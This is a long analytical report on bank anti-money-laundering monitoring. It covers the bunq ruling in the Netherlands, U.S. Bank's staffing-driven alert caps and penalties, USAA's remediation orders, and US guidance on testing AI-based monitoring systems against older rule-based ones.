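The central bank objected that giving every customer the same profile did not count as investigating them. bunq had obtained no specific information from the customer about the purpose of the account, so it was only assuming one. In the central bank's view, bunq learned the real purpose later by monitoring transactions, although the law required it to know the purpose before the relationship began.

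bunq replied that it could get the information in other ways. One was to analyse the data that came with an application through its app, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable.

The tribunal sided with bunq at paragraph 8.6.3, because the law does not prescribe how a bank must establish the purpose of an account. The information only has to be good enough for the bank to assess the risks of serving the customer. A reasoned assumption can meet that standard, and the central bank had not shown that bunq's assumption fell short. The tribunal also rejected the argument about timing. bunq settled on a purpose when it assigned the profile, and later checked whether the profile needed changing.

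A similar dispute concerned business customers who already had accounts. When bunq updated their files, it worked out the purpose of the relationship from information it already held. The central bank wanted bunq to ask the customers. According to the judiciary's summary, quoted by Silicon Canals, the central bank "has not made clear why bunq has to ask these customers additional questions".

The tribunal's test is whether the information works, so evidence about results could have mattered a great deal. The central bank might have shown that customers with the regular profile had laundered money and that a simple question would have helped expose it. According to the published accounts, it relied instead on bunq's failure to ask certain questions, which would have been enough if the law had required them.

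### How the objection to monitoring fell

The central bank's case against bunq's transaction monitoring depended on its case against the profile. To recognise unusual payments, a bank needs to know roughly what is usual for the customer. The central bank argued that bunq could not know this if all its retail customers had the same profile, so its monitoring was inadequate. The tribunal had accepted the way bunq gathered information about customers, so it rejected this argument too, finding at paragraphs 9.3 to 9.5 that bunq could monitor transactions on the basis of the purpose it had established.

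The central bank could have made the stronger argument that even a profile acceptable for opening an account may be too broad for monitoring, because it describes what is normal for a large group and reveals little about any one member. The example of the 22-year-old shows how much activity can fit within the limits. To make this argument, the central bank would have had to show what bunq's monitoring missed, and none of the published accounts of the case describes such evidence.

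The tribunal overturned only part of the instruction. The table combines the chronology and the account of the ruling in the Dutch central bank's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022).

| Duty in the 2019 instruction | Provision | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the purpose of the relationship | Wwft, article 3(2)(c) | Breach not proved |
| Monitor the relationship and its transactions | Wwft, article 3(2)(d) | Breach not proved |
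| Investigate the source of a customer's funds | Wwft, article 3(2)(d) | Breach proved |
| Identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a customer | Wwft, article 3(2)(b) | Breach proved |
| Identify and handle politically exposed persons | Wwft, article 8(5) | Breach proved |
| Comply with a provision of the decree on prudential rules | Decree, article 10(2) | Instruction did not stand |

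Politically exposed persons are people in prominent public positions, whom banks must check more strictly because of the risk of corruption. The tribunal dealt with them in paragraph 11.4 and with the source of funds in paragraph 10.4. Allen & Overy counts breaches on only these two points, while the central bank also counts one on the beneficial owner.

The tribunal found that bunq breached article 3(2)(d) by not doing enough to establish where customers' money came from. The same provision covers transaction monitoring, so the breach is easy to misread, but the tribunal did not find that bunq's system failed to detect suspicious payments. A bank can have an excellent model for picking out odd payments and still breach this duty if nobody finds out what explains them.

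### What the tribunal did not decide

Finextra's *Bunq wins AML case against Dutch Central Bank* reported that the central bank had prohibited bunq from using AI and machine learning for monitoring, and that the court sided with bunq. Pinsent Masons also described the decision as allowing a bank to use AI in its monitoring. Silicon Canals wrote that the central bank had demanded a fixed set of rules, while bunq wanted a learning system. By that account, the case was a direct contest between the two methods.

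These reports exaggerate. The central bank had ordered bunq to end breaches of particular provisions, none of which concerns technology. The word "prohibited" has some basis, because bunq could not have obeyed the order if it had kept relying on the profile and asked its retail customers nothing. But the central bank wanted bunq to ask the customers instead, so nobody had to decide whether a learned system detects more laundering than thresholds written by people.

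The ruling helps banks that want to use machine learning. A Dutch supervisor can no longer treat a customer check as unlawful merely because the bank inferred the purpose of an account from data. Wouter Seinen of Pinsent Masons took the ruling to mean that AI-powered methods are "in principle considered legitimate". That summary is fair if it keeps the words "in principle", because a method that is legitimate in principle can still work badly at a particular bank.

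None of the accounts of the ruling by Bird & Bird, Allen & Overy and Pinsent Masons mentions a detection rate, an estimate of missed cases or a comparison with a rule-based system. The tribunal probably had no such figures, and it did not need them to decide whether the law required a bank to question its customers.

bunq could have tested its method against the central bank's. For six months it might have asked every new customer what the account was for, and hidden the answers from the staff who ran its usual monitoring. One set of alerts would have come from departures from the profile and another from payments that did not fit the stated purpose. A blind review of both sets, as in a parallel run, would then have given the ratio of the two detection rates. The extra question would have cost little, and the result could have embarrassed either side.

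### Who had to prove what

Because the central bank had accused bunq of breaking the law, the central bank had to prove the breach, and bunq did not have to prove that its system was as good as a questionnaire or rules. When the central bank's evidence was insufficient, bunq won on that point regardless of how good its monitoring was.

In the bunq case, thin evidence worked in the bank's favour, which is a reasonable way to treat a party accused of an offence. But a bank with thin data would fail a non-inferiority test, so the ruling is weak evidence about the system and doesn't prove equivalence.

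The burden is also hard to meet by reviewing a few files. Suppose one customer in 1,000 within the regular profile is doing something an analyst would report. A supervisor who reviewed 30 of these customers at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding even one such case. It would need to review about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A supervisor with limited staff will do better to choose files that already look risky. Reviewing those files can prove individual breaches, but it cannot measure the share of cases the system misses.

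After the ruling, a supervisor can win a case like this in two ways. It can find a provision that prescribes what a bank must do, or it can show from actual customers that the bank's chosen method failed.

### How each side read the ruling

bunq (2022) announced that it had won a landmark case on the use of modern technology against money laundering. It described the central bank's approach as "a system resting squarely on the honesty of fraudsters", and its own as the effective one. In a letter to users on the same day, bunq said that the court had ruled firmly in favour of its "technology-driven philosophy".

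bunq has a point about honesty, since a launderer has every reason to lie on a form. Bird & Bird agrees that what a bank learns from monitoring is usually much more accurate than what customers say in advance, though it offers no data. The tribunal did not rule on which approach was more effective, however, and bunq's announcement does not mention the breaches that the central bank had proved.

The central bank began its response with those breaches. It then acknowledged that the tribunal had found "insufficient substantiation" for a number of others, and said it would examine what the ruling meant for its supervision. The response is accurate but plays down the loss, because the central bank had failed on the two points that mattered most to how bunq worked.

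The central bank was not opposed to machine learning in general. bunq pointed out that, a month before the ruling, the central bank had published a study recommending such technology. This was probably *Van herstel naar balans*, which has sections on smarter customer checks, smarter transaction monitoring and network analysis.

In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the finance minister said that the ruling concerned a specific case and that its consequences for supervision were primarily a matter for the central bank. Allen & Overy expected banks to gain some freedom to adapt their customer checks, but warned that the central bank might still take a conservative view.

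The central bank had also imposed two fines on bunq in August 2020, during the dispute over the instruction. It reduced them in December 2022, two months after the tribunal's ruling, and the Rotterdam court reduced them further in August 2023. Dutch News' *Court slashes Bunq fine over money laundering checks* (2023) put the cut at 85 per cent and reported that the judges thought bunq's mistakes far less serious than the central bank had claimed. In a telephone call afterwards, each side indicated that it would not appeal if the other did not.

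### A customer challenges an alert

In a later case, bunq's system flagged a payment by Brenno de Winter, a Dutch cybersecurity expert and privacy activist. The bank asked him to document the source of his income, then blocked his accounts before the deadline it had set. It lifted the block the same day he sent the documents. De Winter wanted to know why bunq had investigated him and how its system worked. He relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

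The Hague District Court ruled against him on these points on 9 September 2024. It accepted that an algorithm had produced the alert without human involvement, but an alert has no legal effect if nobody acts on it. The bank's employees had decided to open the investigation, request the documents and block the accounts, so the process was not automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR, as A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case* explains. The court also allowed bunq to withhold further details of the investigation to help prevent crime, after bunq warned that criminals could use knowledge of the system to get round it.

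De Winter announced an appeal. He believes bunq also uses algorithms to classify customers by risk, and Computable reports that he cites the 2022 case as evidence that the bank uses AI in its investigations.

The court's reasoning applies to false positives, where an employee reviews the alert before it affects the customer, but not to missed cases, where the algorithm has in practice decided alone. Customers cannot discover missed cases through access requests, and outside researchers cannot test a system whose workings the bank may keep secret. Only the bank and its supervisor can look for these errors.

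## U.S. Bank and the suspicious activity below its alert thresholds

American authorities had evidence of what U.S. Bank's monitoring missed, because the bank had collected it. The Dutch central bank did not show such evidence against bunq. From 2007 until April 2012, U.S. Bank's staff investigated samples of activity just below its alert thresholds, and by late 2011 about half of these investigations led to a suspicious transaction report. The bank stopped the sampling and left the thresholds unchanged. In February 2018, the bank and its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to pay $613 million.

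U.S. Bank was the fifth largest bank in the United States, and it used conventional monitoring software. Many banks that now want a learned system would be replacing similar software, and would use it as their baseline.

### Alert limits set by staffing

From 2004 the bank used a commercial product called SearchSpace, which had two main parts. One part, the Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The other was a set of 22 rules, which the bank called Queries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which U.S. Bancorp accepted as accurate, the vendor advised the bank to have the Security Blanket raise a fixed number of alerts a month. The bank started with 1,500 and, although it was growing, had cut the number to 500 by 2009. It also capped the alerts from the six rules that usually raised the most.

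If a bank sets a threshold of 80 and reviews every customer who scores above it, a month with twice as many such customers brings twice as many alerts to review. If the bank instead caps alerts at the 500 highest scores, the customer in 501st place never raises an alert, however high the score. That customer may be more suspicious than most of the 500 reviewed in a quieter month.

In its project memoranda, the bank usually justified the cuts by the need to concentrate on the rules, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would have been a sensible way to use a fixed number of investigators if the bank had not also capped the most active rules. In internal documents from as early as 2005, the bank acknowledged that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than $340 billion in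 assets, it had 32.

Other practices further reduced the number of alerts the bank reviewed. Once an account had raised an alert, the rules could not raise another on it for 90 days, even if the first had led to a report. A later review of three rules concluded that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives suspicious activity reports. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts for wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Some of the 57,000 may be duplicates, but the share reviewed would still be very small.

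### What the bank found below the line

Each month the staff sampled a few items that were less than 10 per cent outside the alert threshold. Investigators reviewed them and decided whether to file a report. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items and reported 17. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer gave this as a rate of 26 per cent in a memo to the chief compliance officer, although 17 out of 47 is 36 per cent. With so few items, the true rate could have been between about 24 and 50 per cent. Even a rate of 24 per cent is very high for customers the bank was ignoring, given that false positives often make up 95 per cent or more of ordinary alerts.

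The results did not improve. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told the same officer that reporting rates for the four rules he tested had averaged between 30 and 80 per cent over the previous year. FinCEN puts the overall average at 50 per cent, which means an investigator could expect to file one more report for every two additional cases opened.

These figures are strong evidence that the bank had set its limits too tightly, but they can't be used to work out how many cases it missed. The samples covered only four rules and a narrow band of activity. The rate of suspicious activity was probably lower further below the thresholds, but nobody measured how quickly it fell. A random sample of all customers without alerts would have made it possible to estimate the total, but would have taken much more work, as described in "Comparing two systems when most missed cases are unseen".

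Sampling near a threshold also misses payments that never receive a score. From May 2009 to July 2014, people without an account could send money through Western Union at the bank's branches. These transfers were one of the bank's riskiest products, but it did not run them through SearchSpace. The bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions in 2012, worth $582 million, and about half came from non-customers.

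In 2014 the bank hired a consultant to measure the effect of the limits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), filed on behalf of the Treasury, gives the results. The consultant sampled 68 accounts that the rules had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38 per cent). For the Security Blanket, the figure was 21 of 97 accounts (22 per cent).

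The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket's limit at 1,000 alerts a month instead of cutting it to 500. That is 17 more reports a month from about 500 more alerts, a yield of 3.4 per cent, which is similar to what many banks accept. The evidence against this cut is therefore much weaker than the evidence against the caps on the rules, and the bank's stated reason for the cut may have been partly right.

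### How the sampling ended

In his December 2009 memo, the anti-money-laundering officer asked for more staff. He projected that the bank would file 47 per cent more reports that year than in 2007 and receive 123 per cent more inquiries from law enforcement, with only 15.6 per cent more staff. A regulator, he wrote, "could very easily argue" that the test results should lead to more reviews. He asked for a meeting, got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators. The committee that tuned the system wanted to lower the thresholds, but had nobody to review the extra alerts.

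In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most of the customers identified in them would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. That prediction rested on a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed, and it ignored how long they took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the main reason for stopping was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank did not have the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because he knew that the bank's supervisor could ask to see them.

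That supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Its examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials not to fit monitoring to the size of the staff. The OCC had also recommended an independent validation of SearchSpace since 2008. As late as 2013, the manager of SearchSpace was writing the validation himself and asking a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that signing did not really involve validating anything.

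During the OCC's reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank did give it documents with monthly alert targets and results from the below-threshold tests. But bank officials did not disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts. The limits stayed in place until 2014, when a new examiner who had once worked at the bank began to question them. A bank that defends its old rules by saying its supervisor examined them should therefore have to say what the supervisor knew.

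### The review of past transactions

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2015) required the bank to review past transactions, hire enough people to clear its alerts and use "statistically valid processes" to validate its thresholds. The bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings at that stage. The review covered 1.7 billion transactions on deposit accounts, along with smaller sets of Western Union transfers and cash services. It produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth $719,465,772.

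About 9 per cent of the new alerts led to a report. This was lower than the rate in the earlier samples, probably because the review went well beyond the narrow band just under the old limits. The table shows FinCEN's breakdown, with averages calculated from its rounded totals.

| Part of the review | Late reports | Value of transactions | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers and cash services | 162 | over $380 million | about $2.3 million |
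| Alert caps, 2012 to 2014 | 987 | over $220 million | about $220,000 |
| Rules, September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | over $90 million | about $170,000 |
| Western Union | 431 | over $12 million | about $28,000 |

The high-risk customers account for the fewest reports but more than half of the money. If a bank compared two systems only by the number of reports, a system that found every Western Union case and none of the high-risk customers would look more than twice as good as one that did the reverse.

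The review covered only six months of each problem, but the bank had kept its caps for at least five years. FinCEN concluded that a full review would have found many more unreported cases.

### The penalties

The Justice Department charged U.S. Bancorp with two felonies and agreed to drop the charges after two years if the company complied with the settlement. The company forfeited $453 million, and the bank paid the OCC's $75 million penalty to the Treasury (U.S. Department of Justice, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*). FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million on top of those payments. The Federal Reserve (2018) added a $15 million penalty and ordered U.S. Bancorp to make sure examiners got complete answers.

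The bank owed these sums partly for its alert limits and partly for failing to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business with more than $2 billion in revenue. SearchSpace raised an alert on his brother's account in April 2011. An analyst asked the branch about the payments, and an employee replied that he was reluctant to contact such a valuable customer. The analyst closed the alert without filing a report. Better detection would not have helped, because the system had already raised the alert that staff failed to follow up.

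In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. This was FinCEN's first penalty on a bank compliance officer for not preventing such failures in a bank's programme, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. FinCEN said that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps and that he had received memos about the overstretched staff. The OCC fined him a further $50,000, according to BankersOnline's *OCC penalizes former U.S. Bank officer*. He neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

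### Known misses and undiscovered ones

None of the authorities specified what share of suspicious activity the bank should have caught. They objected mainly that the bank knew its limits were causing it to miss reportable cases and kept the limits to save money on staff. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that the failures were wilful because employees knew the policies were inadequate and tried to hide this from the OCC. By this reasoning, a bank may miss cases without being at fault, but it has to act when it learns that it is missing many.

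According to the OCC (2018), the reports that U.S. Bank had to file after the review "constituted additional violations", so banks can't assume from this case that they can correct their misses without penalty. Because the bank settled, no court decided how much suspicious activity a sample must contain before a bank has to change its thresholds.

Banks have an awkward incentive not to test below their alert thresholds. The sampling costs little, but acting on the results can be expensive, and a bank that finds missed cases has to report them late. U.S. Bank's own tests also gave the government some of its best evidence.

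That would be a risky conclusion. In a civil case, FinCEN can penalise a bank for reckless disregard or wilful blindness without proving that it knew about its violations. Eight years earlier, FinCEN had penalised Wachovia, another large American bank, for a similar practice. Wachovia had tuned one system to raise about 300 alerts a month on foreign banks, whose customers sent more than six million wire transfers a month through Wachovia. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) faulted Wachovia for keeping little record of any analysis of whether this number of alerts suited the risk. Others can also uncover missed activity later. The consultant and the review used U.S. Bank's old records to reconstruct much of what it had missed.

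A bank that can afford more investigators is clearly better off checking for suspicious activity below its alert thresholds. The incentive not to check is strongest for a bank that suspects it could not afford to investigate what it found, and that bank probably misses the most. It may prefer not to know if discovery seems unlikely. American regulators have since given an assurance about gaps found in pilots, which may help a bank that is testing a new system. A supervisor could also reduce the problem by requiring every bank to sample below its thresholds, and by setting the size of the sample and how far down it must reach. Otherwise a reluctant bank can satisfy a duty to test with a few dozen accounts from the rule that produces the fewest alerts.

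### Matching a poor baseline

Suppose a bank's capped rules raise 1,000 alerts a month, which lead to 600 reports. The next 1,000 alerts, which nobody reviews, would have led to 400 more. A learned system that raises 1,000 alerts leading to 600 reports has matched the capped rules, and one whose alerts lead to 700 has improved on them by 17 per cent. That comparison is accurate, but the baseline of 600 is low because the bank employed too few analysts. With enough analysts to review 2,000 alerts, the old rules would have led to 1,000 reports.

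U.S. Bank carried out a small version of this replacement in February 2013. A new anti-money-laundering officer had ordered an end to the fixed number of Security Blanket alerts. Staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to keep the system raising about 500 alerts a month. Monthly totals then ranged from 380 to 610. The new method was flawed because it matched the old one so closely.

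Extra staff can also make a new system look better than it is. The bank stopped using SearchSpace at the end of 2014, and by 2018 it had increased its compliance staff by 156 per cent, to 540 people, of whom 228 had duties that included investigating alerts. If the bank had filed many more reports afterwards, the totals would not have shown whether the software or the investigators caused the increase. A fairer test would review the same number of alerts from each system, and repeat the comparison with, for example, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 alerts. This would show which system ranks customers better, and how many alerts are worth reviewing.

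A test on past data would be even less reliable, because U.S. Bank had no investigation results for most of the activity just below its limits. The test would have penalized a model for flagging that activity, although about half of the sampled cases were reportable.

A bank should therefore sample activity below its existing thresholds before it uses the old system as a baseline, and lower the thresholds where the sample turns up many reportable cases. The U.S. Department of Justice treated rates "well in excess of 25%" as a sign that the thresholds should come down, but a bank that finds 5 per cent cannot tell from the U.S. Bank case whether its baseline is good enough.

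## USAA Federal Savings Bank and the replacement of its monitoring system

In March 2022, FinCEN and the OCC fined USAA Federal Savings Bank, which serves American military personnel and their families, a net $140 million for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act. The OCC also ordered the bank to repair the way it detected, investigated and reported suspicious activity, which the bank had to do while payments kept arriving. USAA had to show that its repairs worked, whereas in the bunq case the supervisor had to prove that the bank's method failed.

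The OCC's orders set out what a supervisor wanted from a bank whose monitoring had to change. In its order on repairs, the OCC wrote of "rules, thresholds and filters" and of individual scenarios, the usual vocabulary of rule-based monitoring, and referred the bank to general guidance on model risk. It did not call any system at the bank machine learning, name the old system or describe a new one. It also did not mention a pilot, a date when a new system went live, or a count of cases that only the old one caught. Figures on the changeover would have to come from FinCEN's separate consent order, which covers many of the same facts.

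### Growth, late reports and the fines

USAA began as an insurer for army officers and widened its membership several times, most notably in 1996 and 2009. By late 2024 the bank had about $110 billion in assets, according to *'Fundamental breakdown'*, an investigation American Banker published jointly with the San Antonio Current. The bank's controls did not keep up with its growth. In FinCEN's 2022 announcement, its acting director said that millions of dollars in suspicious transactions had passed through without proper reports, and that the bank had "received ample notice and opportunity" to fix its programme.

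The OCC found weaknesses in the bank's internal controls, staffing, training, and oversight of contractors, and in how it identified and evaluated suspicious activity. It also found that the bank had filed suspicious transaction reports late and had not corrected problems the OCC had already pointed out. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings, but USAA accepted on its website that it "did not sufficiently strengthen the capabilities and expertise" it needed.

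The OCC fined the bank $60 million and FinCEN fined it $140 million, but FinCEN credited the OCC's $60 million toward its own penalty. The bank therefore paid FinCEN $80 million, and $140 million in total.

The bank had started repairs before the fines. It said it had invested in new systems, added staff and improved its training. American Banker reported that the bank went from about $1 billion a year in pretax profit before the pandemic to losses of $391 million in 2020 and $463 million in 2021, partly because it was spending more on hiring and technology to satisfy regulators. Lower income from loans also contributed, so the losses don't measure the cost of the repairs. But a lack of money for new technology was probably not the main obstacle by then.

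### What the OCC told the bank to repair

The bank's most urgent task was to work through the backlog its monitoring had already created. The OCC signed its order on 17 March 2022 and gave the bank until 31 March to clear overdue alerts and overdue reviews of high-risk customers. The bank had until 31 July to finish overdue investigations, which take longer.

The OCC guarded against the bank clearing its backlog by changing its definition of "overdue" or by closing alerts without reviewing them properly. It held the bank to the time limits that the bank had set for itself as of 30 November 2021, and did not let it change them without permission. Within 90 days of clearing the backlog, the bank also had to arrange independent testing of the overdue items. The testers had to check the quality of the decisions, including alerts that analysts had closed without an investigation and investigations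 that had ended without a report.

The longer-term repairs covered the monitoring system itself:

| Part of the monitoring | What the bank had to do |
|---|---|
| Data | Validate the inputs from all products, services and transactions, including payments between individuals |
| Gaps | Identify activity that the automated system did not analyse, and check it manually |
| Detection | Measure how well the system and each scenario worked, and adjust them where necessary |
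| Settings | Keep records of how it chose and changed its thresholds |
| Validation | Have the system independently validated, and send the OCC the findings within 30 days |
| Staff | Review within 180 days, and then every year, whether staffing was adequate |

The OCC also told the bank to limit some transactions, including ATM withdrawals and daily mobile cheque deposits. These limits reduce the damage a missed case can cause, however good the monitoring is. They are underrated as a measure for a bank that is about to change systems and doesn't yet know how good the new one is.

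The OCC judged the bank's monitoring by whether it suited the bank's risks, not by whether it matched the old monitoring, which the OCC had found deficient. The bank would not count as compliant until it had made all of these repairs, the repairs were effective, and the OCC had verified them. The OCC added that judging effectiveness "requires sufficient passage of time", so a good test result before launch would not be enough.

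### Two years and nine months later

In December 2024 the OCC replaced the 2022 order, and an older one from 2019, with a single new order. USAA's *Regulatory Update* presented this as good news, citing "progress we have made" on money laundering. That was a fair claim, since the OCC listed only one article of the 2022 order with which the bank still did not comply. But that article covered identifying, evaluating and reporting suspicious activity, and it contained nearly all the requirements in the table above.

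The OCC did not specify which paragraphs of the article the bank was still breaching. American Banker's *OCC issues another 'comprehensive' order against USAA* described the remaining problem as one aspect of reporting. The OCC's 2024 order supports this reading, because its detailed demands on suspicious activity all concern fraud. It required the bank to file fraud-related reports on time and managers to tell the board about any backlog of them. By then, the problem may have been in the work that followed an alert rather than in the automated monitoring, but outsiders cannot be sure.

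Staffing may have been part of the reason. Three former compliance employees told American Banker of heavy workloads and high turnover in 2024, and one recalled being "underwater almost the entire time". They were describing the compliance department in general, and three former employees are not a representative sample. The bank replied that it was upgrading its technology and hiring experienced staff.

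The OCC also ended the 2024 order, in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Fines Flagstar Bank $112,000 for Flood Insurance Violations* (2026). The OCC ends an order when the bank has substantially complied, when the unmet parts no longer fit the bank's circumstances, or when the OCC moves those parts into a new order. The announcement does not give the reason, but substantial compliance is the most likely one. The 2024 order ended more than four and a half years after the fines.

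### Explaining every lost case

An examiner can turn the OCC's requirements into questions for any bank that wants to switch off an old system. The OCC did not write the requirements as questions, and the figures below are invented.

The question to ask before all others is why the new system missed cases that the old one caught. The method in "Comparing two systems when most missed cases are unseen" gives the number of such cases. But the number alone doesn't tell the bank what to do about them, because the causes differ. Suppose both systems have run side by side and analysts trace 200 reported cases that only the old system flagged:

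| Why the new system raised no alert | Cases | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| The payments never reached it | 90 | Repair the data feed and run the same payments again |
| Nobody carried over the relevant rule | 50 | Add the rule, or show that another control covers the activity |
| The new threshold was too high | 40 | Lower it, and count the extra alerts |
| Nobody can tell | 20 | Keep the old system running for similar activity |

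The repeat run tests whether missing data explains the missed cases. If the bank repairs the feed and the new system then flags only 60 of the 90 cases, missing data was not the whole cause of the other 30 misses. The bank also has to check that the new system still flags the cases it caught before the repair.

The 20 unexplained cases deserve more attention than their number alone would justify, because each could be isolated or one of many. The bank can find the extent of the other groups by looking up which payments a broken feed or a missing rule affected. A learned system will tend to leave more cases unexplained, because no one can point to a condition that the payment failed to meet. To investigate them, the bank can change one input at a time and see how the score responds, or check whether the training data led the model to ignore similar customers.

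A bank may decide that it can do without some of the lost reports. The Wolfsberg Group is right that old systems produced many poor ones. But the bank should not leave the decision to the project team, which has a launch date to meet, and it should record the reasons case by case.

All of this has to happen while the old system is still running, or at least while the bank can still run it on stored payments. After that, the bank can no longer identify cases that the old system would have caught and the new one misses, so the new system will appear to have stopped missing things.

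### Payments that neither system receives

Comparing alerts will not reveal a payment type that is absent from both systems. U.S. Bank had such a gap with Western Union transfers for non-customers. The OCC's demand that USAA validate inputs from all products directly addresses this problem, and it requires a separate test.

The bank has to count transactions where they start and again where the monitoring system receives them. It has to do this separately for each product, and compare total value as well as number, because the overall count can be nearly complete even when every transaction for one product is missing. Suppose the bank's payment systems record 2,000,000 transactions in a day and the new monitoring system receives 1,990,000, or 99.5 per cent. If the bank handled 10,000 payments between individuals that day and those are the missing transactions, the new system is not monitoring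 that product at all.

Even a matching count is not enough, because a payment can arrive with an empty or wrong field. If the country code is missing, a rule on transfers to high-risk countries will not flag the payment. A learned model may be worse, since it will often produce a plausible score from a default value and nobody will notice the error.

### Whether staff can handle the alerts

A new system that detects more can still leave a bank worse off if alerts go unreviewed. Suppose 40 analysts each review 15 alerts a day, or 600 in total, and the new system generates 700 each working day. The backlog grows by 100 alerts a day. After six months (126 working days) it reaches 12,600, and a new alert waits about a month to be reviewed.

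The bank would have needed 47 analysts from the start to keep pace with 700 alerts a day. It now needs 60, because it has to review 900 a day to clear the backlog of 12,600 within three months as well. It will probably hire contractors, who do not know its customers. The OCC foresaw this at USAA and told USAA to assess contractors' skills and training before hiring them, and to check the quality of their work.

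An alert in the backlog is in practice a missed case until someone reviews it. The 30-day limit for filing a report may not have started, so a count of late reports will not show the problem at first. An examiner should therefore ask how old the oldest unread alert is, as well as how many alerts there are.

Testing the alerts that analysts closed in a rush takes little work by comparison. If independent reviewers take a random sample of 300 from the 12,600 closed alerts and find no wrong decisions, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Up to about 125 of the closed alerts could still be reportable cases, and the bank should decide before the review whether that many would be acceptable.

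Staffing can also distort the comparison. During a parallel run, the same analysts review alerts from both systems. If they fall behind and review the new system's alerts more hastily, the new system will seem to find less than it does. A bank under a deadline could then mistakenly raise the alert threshold.

### Going back to the old system

The OCC did not explicitly require USAA to be able to return to its old monitoring system if the new one failed after launch. It did forbid significant departures from the approved repair plan without its consent, so if the plan included a new monitoring system, USAA might have had to ask before switching back.

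Returning to the old system is difficult because it needs a valid licence, working data feeds and people who remember how to run it, and a bank starts to lose all of these within months. The old system also needs data on the payments made while it was off, or there will be a gap in the monitoring. If the bank is under an order, the supervisor may already have found the old system inadequate. The bank would then have to choose between returning to a system with a known breach and keeping one whose breaches are unknown.

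A staged change avoids much of this. The bank can move one product at a time, starting with one where a missed case does limited harm, and keep the old rules running on the others. Before each stage, it sets the conditions that would stop the change, such as a data count that fails two days in a row or alerts older than ten working days. Running two systems for longer may be hard to defend to a board that wants the savings, but if the bank cannot afford to do so for a few months, it probably cannot afford the backlog either.

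## American guidance on testing a new system beside the old one

A bank that runs a learned system beside its rules will almost certainly find suspicious activity that the rules missed. The government had used U.S. Bank's own tests against it, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised other banks not to look for missed activity. On 3 December 2018, ten months after the U.S. Bank settlement, FinCEN and four banking agencies issued a joint statement that made it less risky to look. The four agencies were the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA).

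### The assurances on pilots

The agencies encouraged banks to try new methods, including artificial intelligence. They said that a pilot, or limited trial, should not in itself draw supervisory criticism, even if it fails. If an AI pilot finds suspicious activity that the existing process would have missed, the agencies will not automatically assume that the existing process is deficient. Gaps that a pilot exposes "will not necessarily result in supervisory action", according to *Treasury's FinCEN and Federal Banking Agencies Issue Joint Statement*. The agencies also promised not to expect more of a bank because it innovates, and not to criticise a bank for keeping older methods if its programme is effective, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue Joint Statement on Innovation in BSA/AML Compliance*.

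The assurance about gaps makes statistical sense because any second method that works differently will catch something the first did not. In the invented example in "Comparing two systems when most missed cases are unseen", the learned system found 300 cases that the rules missed, and the rules found 200 that the learned system missed. If that bank had started with the learned system and piloted the rules, the pilot would have exposed 200 gaps in the learned system. An examiner who treated every such catch as proof of a deficient process would have to fault nearly every bank that ran a test. The more useful questions are how many cases the old process missed, how serious they were and what the bank did about them.

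The agencies gave no matching assurance about the 200 cases that only the rules caught. They told managers to be careful when deciding whether a new technology was ready to replace or supplement their existing process. A bank therefore has some protection while it compares the two systems, but it switches off the old one at its own risk.

### When the bank knows of a gap

The words "automatically" and "necessarily" leave the agencies free to act. Davis Polk warns that the agencies "are not providing any safe harbors", so meeting particular conditions does not guarantee that a bank will escape a penalty. A bank's usual duties continue during a pilot, including reporting the suspicious customers it finds. The Justice Department, which brought the charges against U.S. Bancorp, did not join the statement.

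The agencies also said that they would assess a bank's existing process independently of the pilot. This protects a bank whose pilot exposes gaps in its rules, and it prevents a bank from using an excellent pilot to excuse bad rules. The drawback is that the pilot may be the best evidence of what the rules miss. An examiner who sets it aside will probably rely on how the bank chose its thresholds and recorded its decisions.

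Suppose that 180 of the 300 new cases involve small firms moving cash through a payment app that no rule covers. The bank reports all 180. If it then writes a rule for the app, or keeps the learned system running on app payments, an examiner has little to object to. But if the bank decides that the pilot costs too much, ends it and leaves the rules as they were, it would be ignoring a known gap, much as U.S. Bank did when it stopped sampling. The assurance about failed pilots would not protect the bank, because the examiner would object to leaving the app payments uncovered.

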